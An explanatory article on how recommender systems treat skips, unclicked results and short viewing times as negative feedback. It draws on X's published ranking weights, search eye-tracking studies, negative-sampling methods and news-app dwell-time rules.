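# Skips, non-clicks and short viewing times as negative signals in recommender systems

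## How a recommender turns inaction into a number

A recommender system is software that picks and orders items, such as posts, songs, videos, news articles or products, for a particular person. It learns from people's past responses to predict how that person will respond to each candidate. Few users rate what they see, so most of the past record contains no explicit feedback. The companies that run these systems therefore have to decide what it means when someone leaves a search result unopened, moves past a post or abandons a song after ten seconds.

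Suppose a user scrolls through a hundred posts in a social feed, likes two, opens the replies to another and does nothing with the remaining ninety-seven. An impression is one showing of one item to one user, whether or not the user looked at it, so the feed produced a hundred impressions. Moving past a post without acting on it is a scroll-past. The nearest equivalent on a page of search results or headlines is a non-click, an impression that the user did not open. A skip is a more definite event, in which the user leaves a song or video that is already playing, or passes a post faster than some limit the platform has set.

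The user didn't tap any of the ninety-seven posts, but may never have looked at some, disliked a few, and read others to the end with pleasure. Facebook's *Taking Into Account Time Spent on Stories* (2015) gives the example of someone who reads a cousin's long account of a trip, and the comments under it, without feeling inclined to like or comment. To detect such interest, Facebook used dwell time, which is how long an item stays on screen or open (for audio and video, the time played). If people spent significantly more time on a story than on most others they looked at, the company took that as a sign of relevance.

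Implicit feedback is behaviour that a system treats as evidence of preference although the user did not mean it as a rating, such as opening a post, lingering on it, scrolling past it or skipping it. Explicit negative feedback is a deliberate rejection, such as pressing "dislike", "not interested", "hide" or "report". The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Taxonomy of User Signals* (2025) places signals on a range from impulsive to deliberative, according to the user's state of mind. A report belongs near the deliberative end and a quick scroll past a post near the impulsive end. Engineers want to use quick scrolls because they are far more common than reports.

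### Four points of entry

A skip or a scroll-past can affect later recommendations through four different parts of a system.

Inaction can become a training label, the value, often 1 or 0, that a model learns to predict for an impression. In the simplest design, a tap gets 1 and everything else gets 0. If the model predicts a tap with probability $p$ and the label is $y$, standard training minimises the log loss, $-[y\log p+(1-y)\log(1-p)]$, and each impression pushes the model's raw output (the log-odds of a tap) in proportion to $y-p$. Suppose the model predicts 3% for every post in the evening above. The three taps each push upward by 0.97, for a total of 2.91. The ninety-seven posts without a tap each push downward by 0.03, also for a total of 2.91. The pushes cancel, so 3% is the right estimate. Without the zeros, every push would be upward, and the model would learn to predict a tap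 on every post.

A system that learns from taps can hardly avoid treating the lack of a tap as evidence. This produces false negatives, which are items labelled as rejected that the user would have wanted, including some the user never saw. Designers can leave out doubtful impressions, give them less weight, or set a dwell threshold, which is the dwell time at which the platform changes how it labels an interaction.

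The second point of entry is the user's history, which many models take as an input. A new history entry changes one user's predictions at the next request, whereas a label changes the model for everyone, but only after training. X (formerly Twitter) has published the code of its "For You" feed. *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), a walk-through of that code, describes a ranking model that takes up to 128 entries from the user's past engagement. The companion model that finds candidate posts encodes the type of each past action and the dwell time. X also keeps a compact record of posts the user has already seen and filters them out of later feeds, so even a post the user completely ignored is unlikely to be shown to them again.

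A third possibility is to predict the unwelcome event itself. The model estimates the probability that a user will skip an item, and the ranking formula subtracts a penalty based on that estimate from the item's score. The designer has to choose which event to predict, define it, and decide how heavily it counts against an item.

Finally, a skip can serve as a negative reward in reinforcement learning. The rule that chooses which items to show, usually a model, is called the policy, and training adjusts it to increase a number called the reward. If a skip carries a reward of −1, training makes the policy less likely to choose similar items in similar circumstances.

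Nothing stops a platform from using several of these at once, so a single flick of the thumb may count two or three times.

### The ranking score

The number by which a feed sorts its candidates is the ranking score. In its usual form it is a weighted sum of predicted actions:

$$\text{score}(u,i)=\sum_a w_a\,P(a\mid u,i)$$

Here $u$ is the user, $i$ is the item, $a$ is an action such as a like or a reply, $P(a\mid u,i)$ is the model's estimate of the chance that the user will take that action on the item, and $w_a$ is the action's weight. The model learns to estimate the probabilities in training, while people at the company set the weights.

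X's recommender predicts how a user will respond to a post and gives each prediction a weight. The January 2026 version predicted fifteen responses, according to PPC Land (2026). Eleven counted in a post's favour: like, reply, repost, quote, click, profile click, video view, photo expansion, share, dwell and following the author. Four counted against it: "not interested", block, mute and report. X did not publish the weights, as the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* noted at the time. They were still missing from the May release. X added them on 13 August, according to Antipov's (2026) *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like").

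The table gives a selection. The August figures come from Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026). The later ones come from Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an analyst's AI-assisted reading of the early December release.

| Predicted action | August 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share by copied link | 20 | 20 |
| Share by direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 4 |
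| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Click | 0.4 | 0.274 |
| Dwell time | 0.004 per second | not given |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 | −234 |

An example with invented probabilities shows how the August weights combine. Suppose a viewer has a 2% chance of liking a post, a 0.1% chance of copying its link and an expected dwell time of five seconds. The viewer also has a 0.02% chance of pressing "not interested" and a 0.001% chance of reporting the post. The like adds 0.01 to the score, the copied link 0.02 and the dwell time 0.02. "Not interested" subtracts about 0.009 and the report about 0.002, leaving a score of roughly 0.039.

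Dwell matters more in that sum than its tiny weight suggests. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, another walk-through of the August code, calculates that 125 seconds of dwell add as much as one certain like. But likes are never certain, and a 2% chance of a like adds only as much as two and a half seconds of dwell, provided that the predicted seconds enter the sum unscaled. The walk-through warns that the model's normalisation may change how much dwell contributes.

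The weights multiply one viewer's predicted probabilities, not running totals of likes and reports. After the release, people divided the size of the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and claimed that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a comment to the code to correct this. As Antipov relays the comment, the probability of a report is on average more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so a report needs a very large weight to have a noticeable effect on the score. At exactly a thousand to one, the average report term would be a little under half the size of the average like term.

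Twitter's 2023 weights were similar. The *Engagement Weight Calculator* reproduces a list in which a like has a weight of 0.5 and negative actions have weights between −74 and −369. Twitter seems not to have weighted dwell time. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute that year, approved of leaving it out because he thought ranking on involuntary attention would amplify "trashy content that people can't help rubbernecking".

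### Does X penalise a post that nobody stopped at?

Accounts of the May 2026 code disagree on whether a short viewing time counts against a post. *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model* counts nineteen predictions, fifteen positive and four negative. All four negatives are explicit rejections, and dwell appears twice on the positive side, once as a yes-or-no prediction and once as a duration. *X For You Feed Algorithm* counts twenty-two predictions in the same release, including a fifth negative, "not_dwelled", which it explains as a penalty on posts that people scroll past fast. It gives this penalty a weight of −1 but says its weights are only illustrative.

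The August release only partly settles the matter. Foreground Digital lists four negative weights, all for explicit rejections. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the yes-or-no dwell prediction had a weight of exactly zero, so only the number of seconds counted. But that walk-through also counts about sixty predictions, three times as many as the table in Foreground Digital's note, so a term missing from the table may still exist in the code. Mick names no scroll-past penalty in the December release. Most likely, X's formula has at some point included a term for posts that users scroll past without stopping, and that term carries little or no weight, though no one has reported a figure for it.

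Mick found a comparable term for video in the December formula. It predicted whether the viewer would finish a clip longer than thirty seconds, but it had a weight of zero. A positive weight would lower the ranking of videos that viewers are predicted to abandon early.

### Losing rank without a penalty

Leaving out penalties protects a post much less than one might expect. In this invented example, a like has a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a stop (the user dwells on the post at all) 0.2, and there are no negative weights.

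| | Chance of like | Chance of reply | Chance of stop | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both posts at first | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Post A after a day | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Post B after a day | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Posts A and B start with the same predictions. People respond to A about as often as the model predicted, but they scroll past B. Each time they do, the impression enters training as a row of zeros (no like, no reply, no stop), and the model's predictions for B fall. The formula subtracts nothing for the skips, and B's score is still positive. But if a post needs a score of at least 0.10 to make it into the feed, B is now too low to appear alongside A.

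In practice, that cut-off removes nearly every candidate. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes a few thousand candidates per request on X, of which fifty remain after ranking and thirty-five are shown. Most of the others would be dropped even without a penalty. In the invented case, B's score fell by 0.09 through inaction alone, while a report weight of −100 and a one-in-two-thousand chance of a report would have lowered it by 0.05.

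Now add an explicit penalty of 0.2 for failing to stop. With $p$ as the chance of a stop, the two dwell terms together come to

$$0.2\,p-0.2\,(1-p)=0.4\,p-0.2$$

The constant −0.2 is the same for every post, so it does not affect their order. The only other difference is that the stop weight is 0.4 instead of 0.2. Penalising the scroll-past therefore produces the same ranking as doubling the bonus for stopping, and both widen the gap between A and B from 0.09 to 0.13. A company can truthfully state that it does not penalise posts for being ignored while ranking them exactly as a penalty would.

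The equivalence breaks down where later steps treat the score as more than a sorting key, and X has such steps. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75, which shrinks a high score by more points than a low one, so subtracting a constant beforehand can change the order after all. It also handles totals below zero separately. In an earlier version of the scoring function, which the site skills.sh reproduces, a total $s$ of zero or more gets a small offset $\varepsilon$ added to it, and a negative total becomes

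$$\frac{s+N}{W}\,\varepsilon$$

where $N$ is the sum of the negative weights and $W$ the sum of the weights. This squeezes every post with a negative total into a thin band beneath all the others, though the bad posts keep their order among themselves. Under the scroll-past penalty above, Post A would score −0.01 and drop into that band, although nobody had objected to it.

### Who sets the weights

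The model at X learns from behaviour how likely a reply or a report is, but staff decide how much each action counts, and they change these weights often. Mick tracked the weight on "not interested" from −43.2 in August through −47.52, −52.272 and −53.07 to −55.72 in early December. The penalty grew by more than a quarter, but the weight on a like grew faster, so the penalty fell from about 86 times the size of the weight on a like to about 79 times. The penalty did grow relative to the weight on a copied link, which stayed at 20, so whether X became more or less responsive to the "not interested" button over the autumn depends on which positive action it is compared with.

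Designers also choose which events count. Antipov notes that a negative reaction affects X's ranking only if the post reached the user through the home feed. A crowd that follows a link from a chat group to report a post should therefore not have the same effect on its ranking. This rule reflects a judgement about what a report means when the user went looking for the post. Designers have to make the same kind of judgement about scroll-pasts far more often and with less evidence, since the user has given no reason and may not have noticed the post.

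X is unusual in letting outsiders see anything of how its recommender uses inaction, but what they can see is limited. In *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (Engadget, 2026), researchers said the January code was of little use for understanding how the platform works. The August release addressed the complaint about missing weights, but it could not show whether those weights track what users want, because a configuration file contains no evidence about users. Every platform that learns from inaction faces the questions of which inactions should count as rejection and who decides.

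## Unclicked search results and untouched catalogue items

Research on web search offers unusually direct evidence about which inactions count as rejection, because experimenters recorded what people looked at before they clicked. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005), Cornell undergraduates used Google to answer ten questions while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Five questions required finding a particular page, such as the homepage of a statistician named Michael Jordan, and five required finding a fact, such as the location of New York's tallest mountain. The students wrote their own queries and did not know that the researchers were interested in the results page. The tracker logged fixations, pauses of about 200 to 300 milliseconds in which people take in most of what they read.

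In the first phase, the researchers got usable recordings from 29 of 34 students. In the second, they secretly changed the order of the results for some students. Of the 16 students with usable recordings, six saw Google's own order, five saw the top two results swapped, and five saw the whole page (usually ten results) in reverse. When asked afterwards, none of them said they had suspected anything.

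Five other people then ranked the results, shown in shuffled order, by how promising each title and extract looked. When two judges each preferred one of a pair of results, they chose the same one 89.5% of the time in the first phase. That is roughly the highest agreement with the judges that could be expected of preferences inferred from clicks.

### Above the click and below it

People read roughly from top to bottom. They looked at the first two results almost at once and about equally often. Attention fell from the third result on, and fell again around the sixth or seventh, where most people had to scroll. Before clicking the top result, people had looked at the second in 57% of cases and at the sixth in 4%.

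These habits suggested a rule that the researchers called "Click > Skip Above", where a "skip" is a non-click higher up the page than a click. If someone clicks results 1, 3 and 5 on a page of seven, the rule treats result 3 as better than result 2, and result 5 as better than results 2 and 4. It implies nothing about results 6 and 7, which the person may never have reached. It also doesn't show whether result 2 was bad or only worse than results 3 and 5.

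In the first phase, the rule agreed with the human judges on 80.8% of the pairs for which the judge had a preference, compared with 50% expected by chance. In the second phase, agreement was 88.0% for the normal order, 79.6% for the swapped order and 83.0% for the reversed order, and the differences were not statistically significant. Judges in the second phase also rated the pages behind the links. The rule agreed with those ratings 78.2% of the time, while the judges agreed with each other 86.4% of the time. About one inferred rejection in five therefore contradicted a judge's preference, which is not much more often than the judges contradicted each other.

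Non-clicks below a click are much weaker evidence of rejection than non-clicks above one. When the researchers compared a clicked result with the unclicked one directly below it, agreement was even higher, at 84.1% in the first phase, but such pairs mostly repeat Google's own ordering, which was usually right. Someone who blindly clicked the top result every time would have produced 62.4% agreement. With the order of results reversed, the rule scored only 70.0%. That still beat chance, as one would expect if people glance at the next result about half the time.

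The second phase was small and included only students. A follow-up, *Evaluating the accuracy of implicit feedback from clicks and query reformulations*, found that preferences inferred from clicks were also reasonably accurate across the several result pages a person sees while rewording a query.

Students did not always judge the results they looked at on relevance alone, however. When the judges preferred the second result to the first in Google's normal order, students clicked only the first in five cases and only the second in two. In the swapped order, the counts were ten and seven. Students seem to have trusted Google to put the best result first. They also clicked less relevant results when the whole page was poor. Joachims and colleagues therefore advised against treating a click as an absolute judgement of relevance, and preferred to use clicks to compare results the person had probably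 seen.

### The examination model

A simple probability model captures most of this. It supposes that a person clicks a result exactly when they examine it and find it relevant, and that the chance of examining it depends on where it appears:

$$P(\text{click})=P(\text{examined})\times P(\text{relevant})$$

Write $e$ for the chance of examination and $r$ for the chance of relevance before anyone has seen the user's response. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an unclicked result was relevant after all is

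$$P(\text{relevant}\mid\text{no click})=\frac{r(1-e)}{1-er}$$

The numerator is the probability that the result was relevant but the user never examined it. The denominator is the total probability that the result went unclicked, for any reason.

If a search result has a 0.20 prior probability of relevance and a 90% chance of having been examined, a non-click lowers its probability of relevance to 0.02/0.82, or about 0.024. With only a 30% chance of examination, a non-click lowers it to 0.14/0.94, or about 0.149. A non-click is therefore much stronger evidence against a result that the user probably examined.

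The eye-tracking data can supply realistic values of $e$. The table shows how often people who clicked the third result had looked at each of its neighbours before clicking. The last column applies the formula with the same invented prior of 0.20.

| Unclicked result | Looked at before the click on result 3 | Chance of relevance after the non-click |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.9% | 0.061 |
| 2 | 82.6% | 0.042 |
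| 4 | 47.8% | 0.115 |
| 5 | 21.7% | 0.164 |
| 6 | 8.7% | 0.186 |

Position bias is the extra clicks an item gets because of where it appears. Under the model, dividing an item's click rate by the chance that users examine it removes this bias. Suppose 9% of users click an item in a slot that 90% examine, while 6% click another item in a slot that 30% examine. The second item has a lower click rate, but its estimated relevance is 0.20, compared with 0.10 for the first.

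This only works if the designer knows $e$, which can't be read directly from ordinary click logs. A 6% click rate could come from 30% examination and 20% relevance, or from 60% examination and 10% relevance. Moving the same item between slots at random helps to separate examination from relevance. If an item gets three times as many clicks in the top slot as in a lower one, the whole difference is due to examination under this model. Some of it may instead come from users' trust in the top result, which the model leaves out.

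Some unclicked recommendations were never seen by a person. *RARD* (Beel, Carevic and colleagues, 2017) presents a log of 57.4 million recommendations from a German digital library for the social sciences, of which users clicked 77,468, or 0.135%. An unknown share of the recommendations went to web crawlers, the programs that index pages for search engines, which seldom run the script that records clicks. The library's system chose its recommendation method at random for each request, so crawlers should have lowered every method's click rate about equally, and comparisons between methods still make sense. But a model trained on the log as if every row recorded a person's judgment would learn partly from crawler traffic.

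### Items the user never touched

An unclicked search result at least appeared on a page. A customer never notices most of a shop's or television service's catalogue, and the data often don't show which items the customer did notice.

*Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008) addresses this problem in a recommender for a digital television service. The data covered four weeks of viewing on about 300,000 set-top boxes and some 17,000 programmes. Of the roughly five billion possible pairs of box and programme, only 32 million, about 0.6%, involved any viewing. A household may leave a programme unwatched because nobody there likes it, but also because nobody has heard of it or because a favourite is on another channel.

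Their solution was to give every pair two numbers, a preference and a confidence. The preference $p_{ui}$ is 1 if user $u$ watched any of programme $i$ and 0 otherwise. The confidence is

$$c_{ui}=1+\alpha\,n_{ui}$$

where $n_{ui}$ is the number of times the user watched the programme, with 0.7 standing for 70% of one showing. A value of 40 for $\alpha$ worked well. A blank therefore gets a preference of 0 with a confidence of 1, and one complete viewing gets a preference of 1 with a confidence of 41. The model represents each user and each programme by a list of numbers, $x_u$ and $y_i$, and predicts the preference by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. Training minimises

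$$\sum_{u,i}c_{ui}\,(p_{ui}-x_u^{\top}y_i)^2+\lambda\Big(\sum_u\lVert x_u\rVert^2+\sum_i\lVert y_i\rVert^2\Big)$$

In the first part, an error on a programme that someone watched once counts 41 times as much as an equal error on a blank. The second part keeps the model's numbers small so that it does not fit the data too closely.

The confidence levels improved the results. The researchers ranked all programmes for each user and checked the positions of those the user watched in the following week, excluding any already watched in the training period. Random ranking would put these programmes 50% of the way down the list on average, and ranking by popularity put them at 16.46%. A model that used 100 numbers to describe each user and each programme put them at 10.49% when trained on plain ones and zeros, and at 8.56% when confidence levels were added.

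But each blank still pulls the prediction towards zero, and an obscure programme has a great many blanks. If two programmes would each appeal to 20% of 1,000 households, but 90% of the households come across the first and only 2% come across the second, then 180 watch the first and four watch the second. If the model had to give each programme a single score for all households, the formula would give the first 0.90 and the second 0.14. The second programme's 996 blanks include 196 false negatives from households that would have enjoyed it.

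Hu and colleagues recognised this weakness. They gave the same confidence to every programme a viewer had not watched because this greatly reduced computation, and suggested that a more careful version would vary the confidence with the programme's availability.

### Comparing pairs

Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR) makes a weaker assumption about items a user hasn't touched. In *BPR*, Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2009) objected to filling these blanks with zeros because the system will later have to rank the same items. A model flexible enough to fit such data perfectly would give every untouched item a zero and could not rank them. In practice, only regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely, prevents this.

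BPR instead assumes that a user prefers each item they have touched to each item they have not. It infers nothing about two touched items or two untouched ones. If the model gives user $u$ a score of $\hat{x}_{ui}$ for a touched item $i$ and $\hat{x}_{uj}$ for an untouched item $j$, training maximises

$$\sum_{(u,i,j)}\ln\sigma(\hat{x}_{ui}-\hat{x}_{uj})-\lambda\lVert\Theta\rVert^2,\qquad\sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

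where $\Theta$ stands for all the model's parameters. The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that the user prefers $i$. There are far too many such triples to go through, so the algorithm picks them at random. Choosing untouched items to play the part of rejected ones is called negative sampling, and it remains standard practice.

The assumption fails whenever the user would have preferred an item they had never come across, and these errors can have a large effect on training. Each triple pushes the two scores apart in proportion to $1-\sigma(\hat{x}_{ui}-\hat{x}_{uj})$. Suppose the touched item has a score of 1. This factor is about 0.05 for an untouched item that the model scores at −2, but about 0.73 for one it scores at 2, roughly 15 times as large. If the model was right to rate the second item highly, training makes the larger correction for the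 item whose lack of interaction was more misleading.

If a user would enjoy 5% of the catalogue items they have not touched, an average of one in twenty randomly drawn negatives is false. With four negatives drawn for each positive, nearly a fifth of the positives come with at least one false negative.

### Weighting by the chance of exposure

The examination model suggests a remedy for both methods. Let $e$ now be the chance that the user came across the item at all. A blank deserves weight only so far as it reflects a real decision, so its weight should be the probability that the user came across the item, given that they did not choose it:

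$$w=P(\text{exposed}\mid\text{untouched})=\frac{e(1-r)}{1-er}$$

In the television example, 20 of the 1,000 households came across the obscure programme, of which four watched it and 16 passed it up. The formula gives each of the 996 blanks a weight of about 0.016, so together they count as 16 rejections. Four viewings against 16 rejections gives the correct appeal of 20%. For the well-known programme, the weight is about 0.88, so the 820 blanks count as 720 rejections, and 180 viewings against 720 rejections again gives 20%. If viewings and blanks had equal weight, the estimates would be 18% for the well-known programme and 0.4% for the obscure one.

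In BPR, the same weight can multiply each sampled pair or determine how likely each untouched item is to be drawn. The weight depends on $r$, which the system is learning, so training has to alternate between estimating appeal and recalculating the weights.

The result depends heavily on $e$, which the designer must estimate from something other than the choices themselves, such as a log of impressions, the programme schedule or an experiment that shows items at random. Popularity is a flawed substitute because people are more likely to want popular items as well as to have heard of them.

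The correction also assumes that exposure and appeal are unrelated once the model accounts for its information about the user and the item. Recommenders undermine this assumption by showing people items they are predicted to like. The correction further assumes that people choose every appealing item they come across, which cannot be true when two good programmes are on at the same time. Finally, it cannot help with an item that has had no exposure, because the formula gives every blank for that item a weight of zero, leaving the system with no evidence of whether the item appeals to people.

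A platform that logs its impressions can avoid part of the problem by taking negatives from items it showed, as LinkedIn does with posts that members ignored, but it still has to judge whether users looked at those items.

### Sampled negatives in 2026

Yin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct and Weight*, published in January, tried to remove false negatives without estimating exposure. They start from the fact that a random draw from the catalogue mixes items the user would like with items the user would not. If $\tau$ is the share the user would like, the distribution of true negatives is

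$$p^-=\frac{p-\tau p^+}{1-\tau}$$

where $p$ is the distribution of all items and $p^+$ that of liked items. Training can sample from $p$, use the items the user has touched as a stand-in for $p^+$, and subtract. Say the average penalty is 1.4 across random items and 5 across touched ones, and that $\tau$ is 0.1. The corrected penalty for true negatives is then (1.4 − 0.5)/0.9, or 1.0. A second adjustment gives less weight to an untouched item the higher the model scores it relative to the touched one, since it may well be a hidden favourite. BPR pushes hardest on just these items.

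On three sets of Amazon reviews and one of location check-ins, the combined method beat the best rival by 2% to 7% on a standard measure of the top twenty recommendations. Its margin over BPR was sometimes much larger. On Amazon books, with the simplest model, it put 16.3% of the held-out items in the top twenty, compared with 6.7% for BPR. But most of that gap has little to do with false negatives, because an ordinary softmax loss, which compares each touched item with many others at once, reached 15.6%.

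The study's own breakdown, which used a different model, supports this. Subtracting the hidden positives alone improved on the softmax loss by less than 1% on all four datasets, the weighting alone by 2% to 5%, and the two together by 7% to 20%. Results also changed little as the assumed share of hidden positives rose from 5% to 12%. This makes the method easy to use, but it also means that good results are not evidence that the assumed share is right.

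In October, Rajpal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Before Sampling*, instead looked for negatives they could justify. Their main data came from the software company Intuit, which had offered nine products to business customers and recorded who bought within 30 days. The method searches for simple rules, such as a low account balance combined with few direct deposits, that identify customers who rarely buy a product. A rule must cover enough customers, show a drop in purchases that is unlikely to be due to chance, improve on simpler rules, and apply more to this product than to others. Customers who fit the rule but never received an offer become candidate negatives.

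The researchers tested the rules on held-out customers who had received offers. The customer-product pairs that the rules picked out had ended without a purchase 94.9% of the time, compared with 91.4% when the same number of customers for each product was picked at random. Using a language model to remove rules that made no business sense lowered the rules' figure to 89.0%.

Better negatives did not reliably produce a better recommender. With four negatives for each positive, the rules beat random sampling by 12.5% on a measure of how well the model picked out buyers. With two, random sampling did slightly better than the rules and gave the best score of any setting. On logs from an online shop, where most visitors have few recorded actions, the rules did no better than random sampling. Rajpal and colleagues warn against treating their method as a way to recover unobserved dislike. It finds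 customers who resemble people who did not buy within 30 days, and not buying is itself only a kind of non-click.

The same ambiguity arises with chatbots. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, March 2026) studies how to learn whether users liked an answer from actions such as copying it. People may copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy a line of conversation, however much they enjoy it. The paper therefore assumes that people copy an answer when they both like it and are inclined to act on it, neither of which is observed directly. Apart from a small stabilising term, its formula for the chance that someone liked an uncopied answer is the same as the one given above for unclicked search results. The method is provably unbiased if its estimates of those chances are correct. The experiments could not test this on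 real behaviour, because the researchers simulated the copying from datasets of explicit ratings.

### Why crude negatives often work

All of this may not matter in practice. Random negatives are easy to generate, BPR has been in use since 2009, and random sampling was competitive with more careful methods in the 2026 results.

The examination model explains part of that success. If users were equally likely to see every item, treating all blanks as rejections would shrink every item's estimated appeal by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged. When exposure differs, it pushes little-seen items below well-seen ones of equal or greater appeal.

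Offline tests are poorly suited to detecting this damage. The usual test hides some of each user's past clicks, trains the model on the rest, and checks whether it ranks the hidden items near the top. But the hidden clicks came from the same uneven exposure as the training clicks. In the earlier example, 90% of users examined one item and 9% clicked it, while 30% examined the other and 6% clicked it. A model that ranks the first item higher will do better in the test, although the second has twice the appeal. The test also counts it as a mistake when the model puts an untouched item at the top, even if the user would have loved it.

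Hu and colleagues made a similar point about their own results. Their test measured how well a model predicts what people will watch, but a recommender is meant to lead them to things they would not otherwise have found. Removing programmes the user had already watched brought the test somewhat closer to that purpose.

Clicks can also be false positives, recorded on items the user turned out not to want. In *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Recommendation*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020) trained one model on all the clicks in a news dataset and another only on clicks that led to at least ten seconds of reading. They tested both on the longer reads, and the model trained on all clicks found 24% fewer of them in its top twenty. A test that counted every click as a success would also have rewarded predicting the short visits. The researchers did not address false negatives, arguing that false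 positives do more harm because positives are much scarcer than negatives.

An offline test can therefore show that one model is better than another at predicting past choices under the conditions in which people made them. Finding out whether users would have welcomed items they never saw requires showing them those items. One way is an A/B test, which randomly gives each user one of two versions of a system and compares how the two groups behave. Another is to collect a dataset in which nearly every user has seen every item.

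Rajpal and colleagues used a dataset of the latter kind, in which almost all of 1,411 users had been shown all of 3,327 short videos. They thinned the data until 5% of the outcomes were positive, then hid three-quarters of the positives from the training data so that these looked like rejections. Random sampling scored 0.094 on their accuracy measure, and their rules scored 0.134. A popular alternative, which picks the untouched items that the model currently rates highest, scored lowest, at 0.080, and picked the largest share of false negatives. When no positives were hidden, random sampling scored 0.153 and the rules scored 0.109.

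## Short reads after a click in news apps

A reader who opens an article and leaves within seconds has certainly noticed it, whereas someone who doesn't click may not have. But people click because of a headline or picture, and can only judge the article after opening it. A model trained only on clicks therefore learns to favour headlines that attract people, whether or not they like the articles.

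Suppose a news app shows two articles 1,000 times each. The first has a misleading headline and gets 100 clicks, but 70 of those readers leave almost at once. The second gets 60 clicks, and only six of those readers leave that quickly. The first article has the higher click rate, 10% to 6%, but if quick exits count as negatives, the second scores higher, 5.4% to 3%.

Relabeling quick exits requires a dwell-time threshold. Web search used one long before the news apps described here, which chose shorter times.

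### Thirty seconds in web search

By convention, search researchers treat a click as satisfied if the person spends at least 30 seconds on the page. *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction* (Kim, Hassan and colleagues, 2014) credits the figure to *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search* (Fox, Karnawat and colleagues, 2005). Fox and colleagues used a browser plug-in to ask people how satisfied they were as they searched. The answers correlated strongly with people's search behaviour, including the time they spent on a clicked result.

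The convention was a way to pick out clicks that had probably succeeded. It does not justify labelling every shorter click as a failure, which is a much stronger step.

*Display Time as Implicit Feedback* (Kelly and Belkin, 2004), published a year before Fox's study, had already given reason to doubt any single figure. Kelly and Belkin gave seven doctoral students laptops that logged their activity for fourteen weeks. Each week, the students sorted pages they had viewed by the task they had been working on, and rated each page's usefulness for that task from 1 to 7. They rated a total of about 4,800 pages.

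Only one of the seven students showed a statistically significant link between usefulness and the time a page stayed on screen. For five of them, the time varied significantly with the task. One student kept news pages open longer than shopping pages, and another kept them open longer than job advertisements. Some students were also consistently slower than others. The typical page stayed open for about 12 seconds. If the times followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, nearly three-quarters of them were under 30 seconds, yet every student's average rating was above the midpoint of the scale. Seven students are far too few to establish a general rule, as Kelly and Belkin acknowledged, but they are enough to show that a threshold suited to one person or task can fail for another.

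The study also had trouble measuring how long people spent on each page. The logging software sometimes crashed, and the researchers had hoped to fill the gaps with times from a proxy server, which recorded each page request. But for pages with both measurements, the two were essentially unrelated, with a correlation of 0.013. Search engines have a similar problem because they record only the next click or query on their own results page. *Comparing Client and Server Dwell Time Estimates for Click-Level Satisfaction Prediction* gives the example of a search for "Garfield" in which the same click could have a dwell time of 145 seconds in the search engine's records and 40 seconds in the browser's. The strictness of a 30-second rule therefore depends on where the time is measured.

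In 2006, White and Kelly tested adapting the threshold to the task and to the user. Adapting it to the task improved search results, according to *Personalizing Information Retrieval Using Task Features*.

Kim and colleagues found that the dwell time that signals satisfaction depends on the page. Human judges rated a 19-second visit as satisfied when the searcher wanted to know what to serve with chicken Parmesan, but a 55-second visit as dissatisfied when the query was about abdominal aortic aneurysms. The researchers then compared dwell times across a larger set of clicks, counting a click as dissatisfied if the person went on to reword the query. Satisfied clicks became more common than dissatisfied ones only after about 160 seconds on easy pages and more than 200 seconds on difficult pages.

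The researchers deliberately put equal numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied clicks in the sample, which helps make 30 seconds look far too short in these figures. In ordinary traffic, their judges rated 82.8% of clicks as satisfied. At that rate, a click at the 160-second mark would be nearly five times as likely to be satisfied as not. The right threshold therefore depends on both the page and how often the service disappoints people.

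### Yahoo's adjustment for device and format

Yi, Hong and colleagues reported in *Beyond Clicks* (2014) that Yahoo users spent less time per article on phones and tablets than on desktop computers, and less time on a slideshow than on an article. A model that applied a single viewing-time threshold would have underestimated users' interest in slideshows and in articles they read on phones and tablets.

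Their remedy was to compare each visit with others of the same kind. For a visit of $t$ seconds to content type $c$ on a given device, they calculated

$$z=\frac{\ln t-\mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of dwell time for that combination. They then converted $z$ into the equivalent time on an ordinary article. To take invented figures, if a typical visit lasts 20 seconds for a slideshow on a phone and 60 seconds for an article, and the spread is the same for both, then 40 seconds on the slideshow counts as 120 seconds on the article.

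This adjustment removes differences between groups, whatever their cause. If people left slideshows early because most slideshows were bad, the adjustment would hide that. Video platforms have the same problem when they adjust watch time for a video's length.

### WeChat's "valid reads"

Xie, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Reweighting Clicks with Dwell Time in Recommendation*, describe a fuller set of rules for Top Stories, an article feed in the Chinese messaging app WeChat. Nearly 19% of clicks there lasted less than 15 seconds. The system counts a click as a "valid read" if it meets any of three conditions:

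- The reader stayed for more than 15 seconds. This accounts for 89.9% of valid reads.
- The reader has clicked fewer than seven items in the past week (2.9%). The system has so little data on these light users that it keeps even their brief reads.
- The read was longer than the shortest 10% of past reads of the same item (7.2%). This protects short news items and videos.

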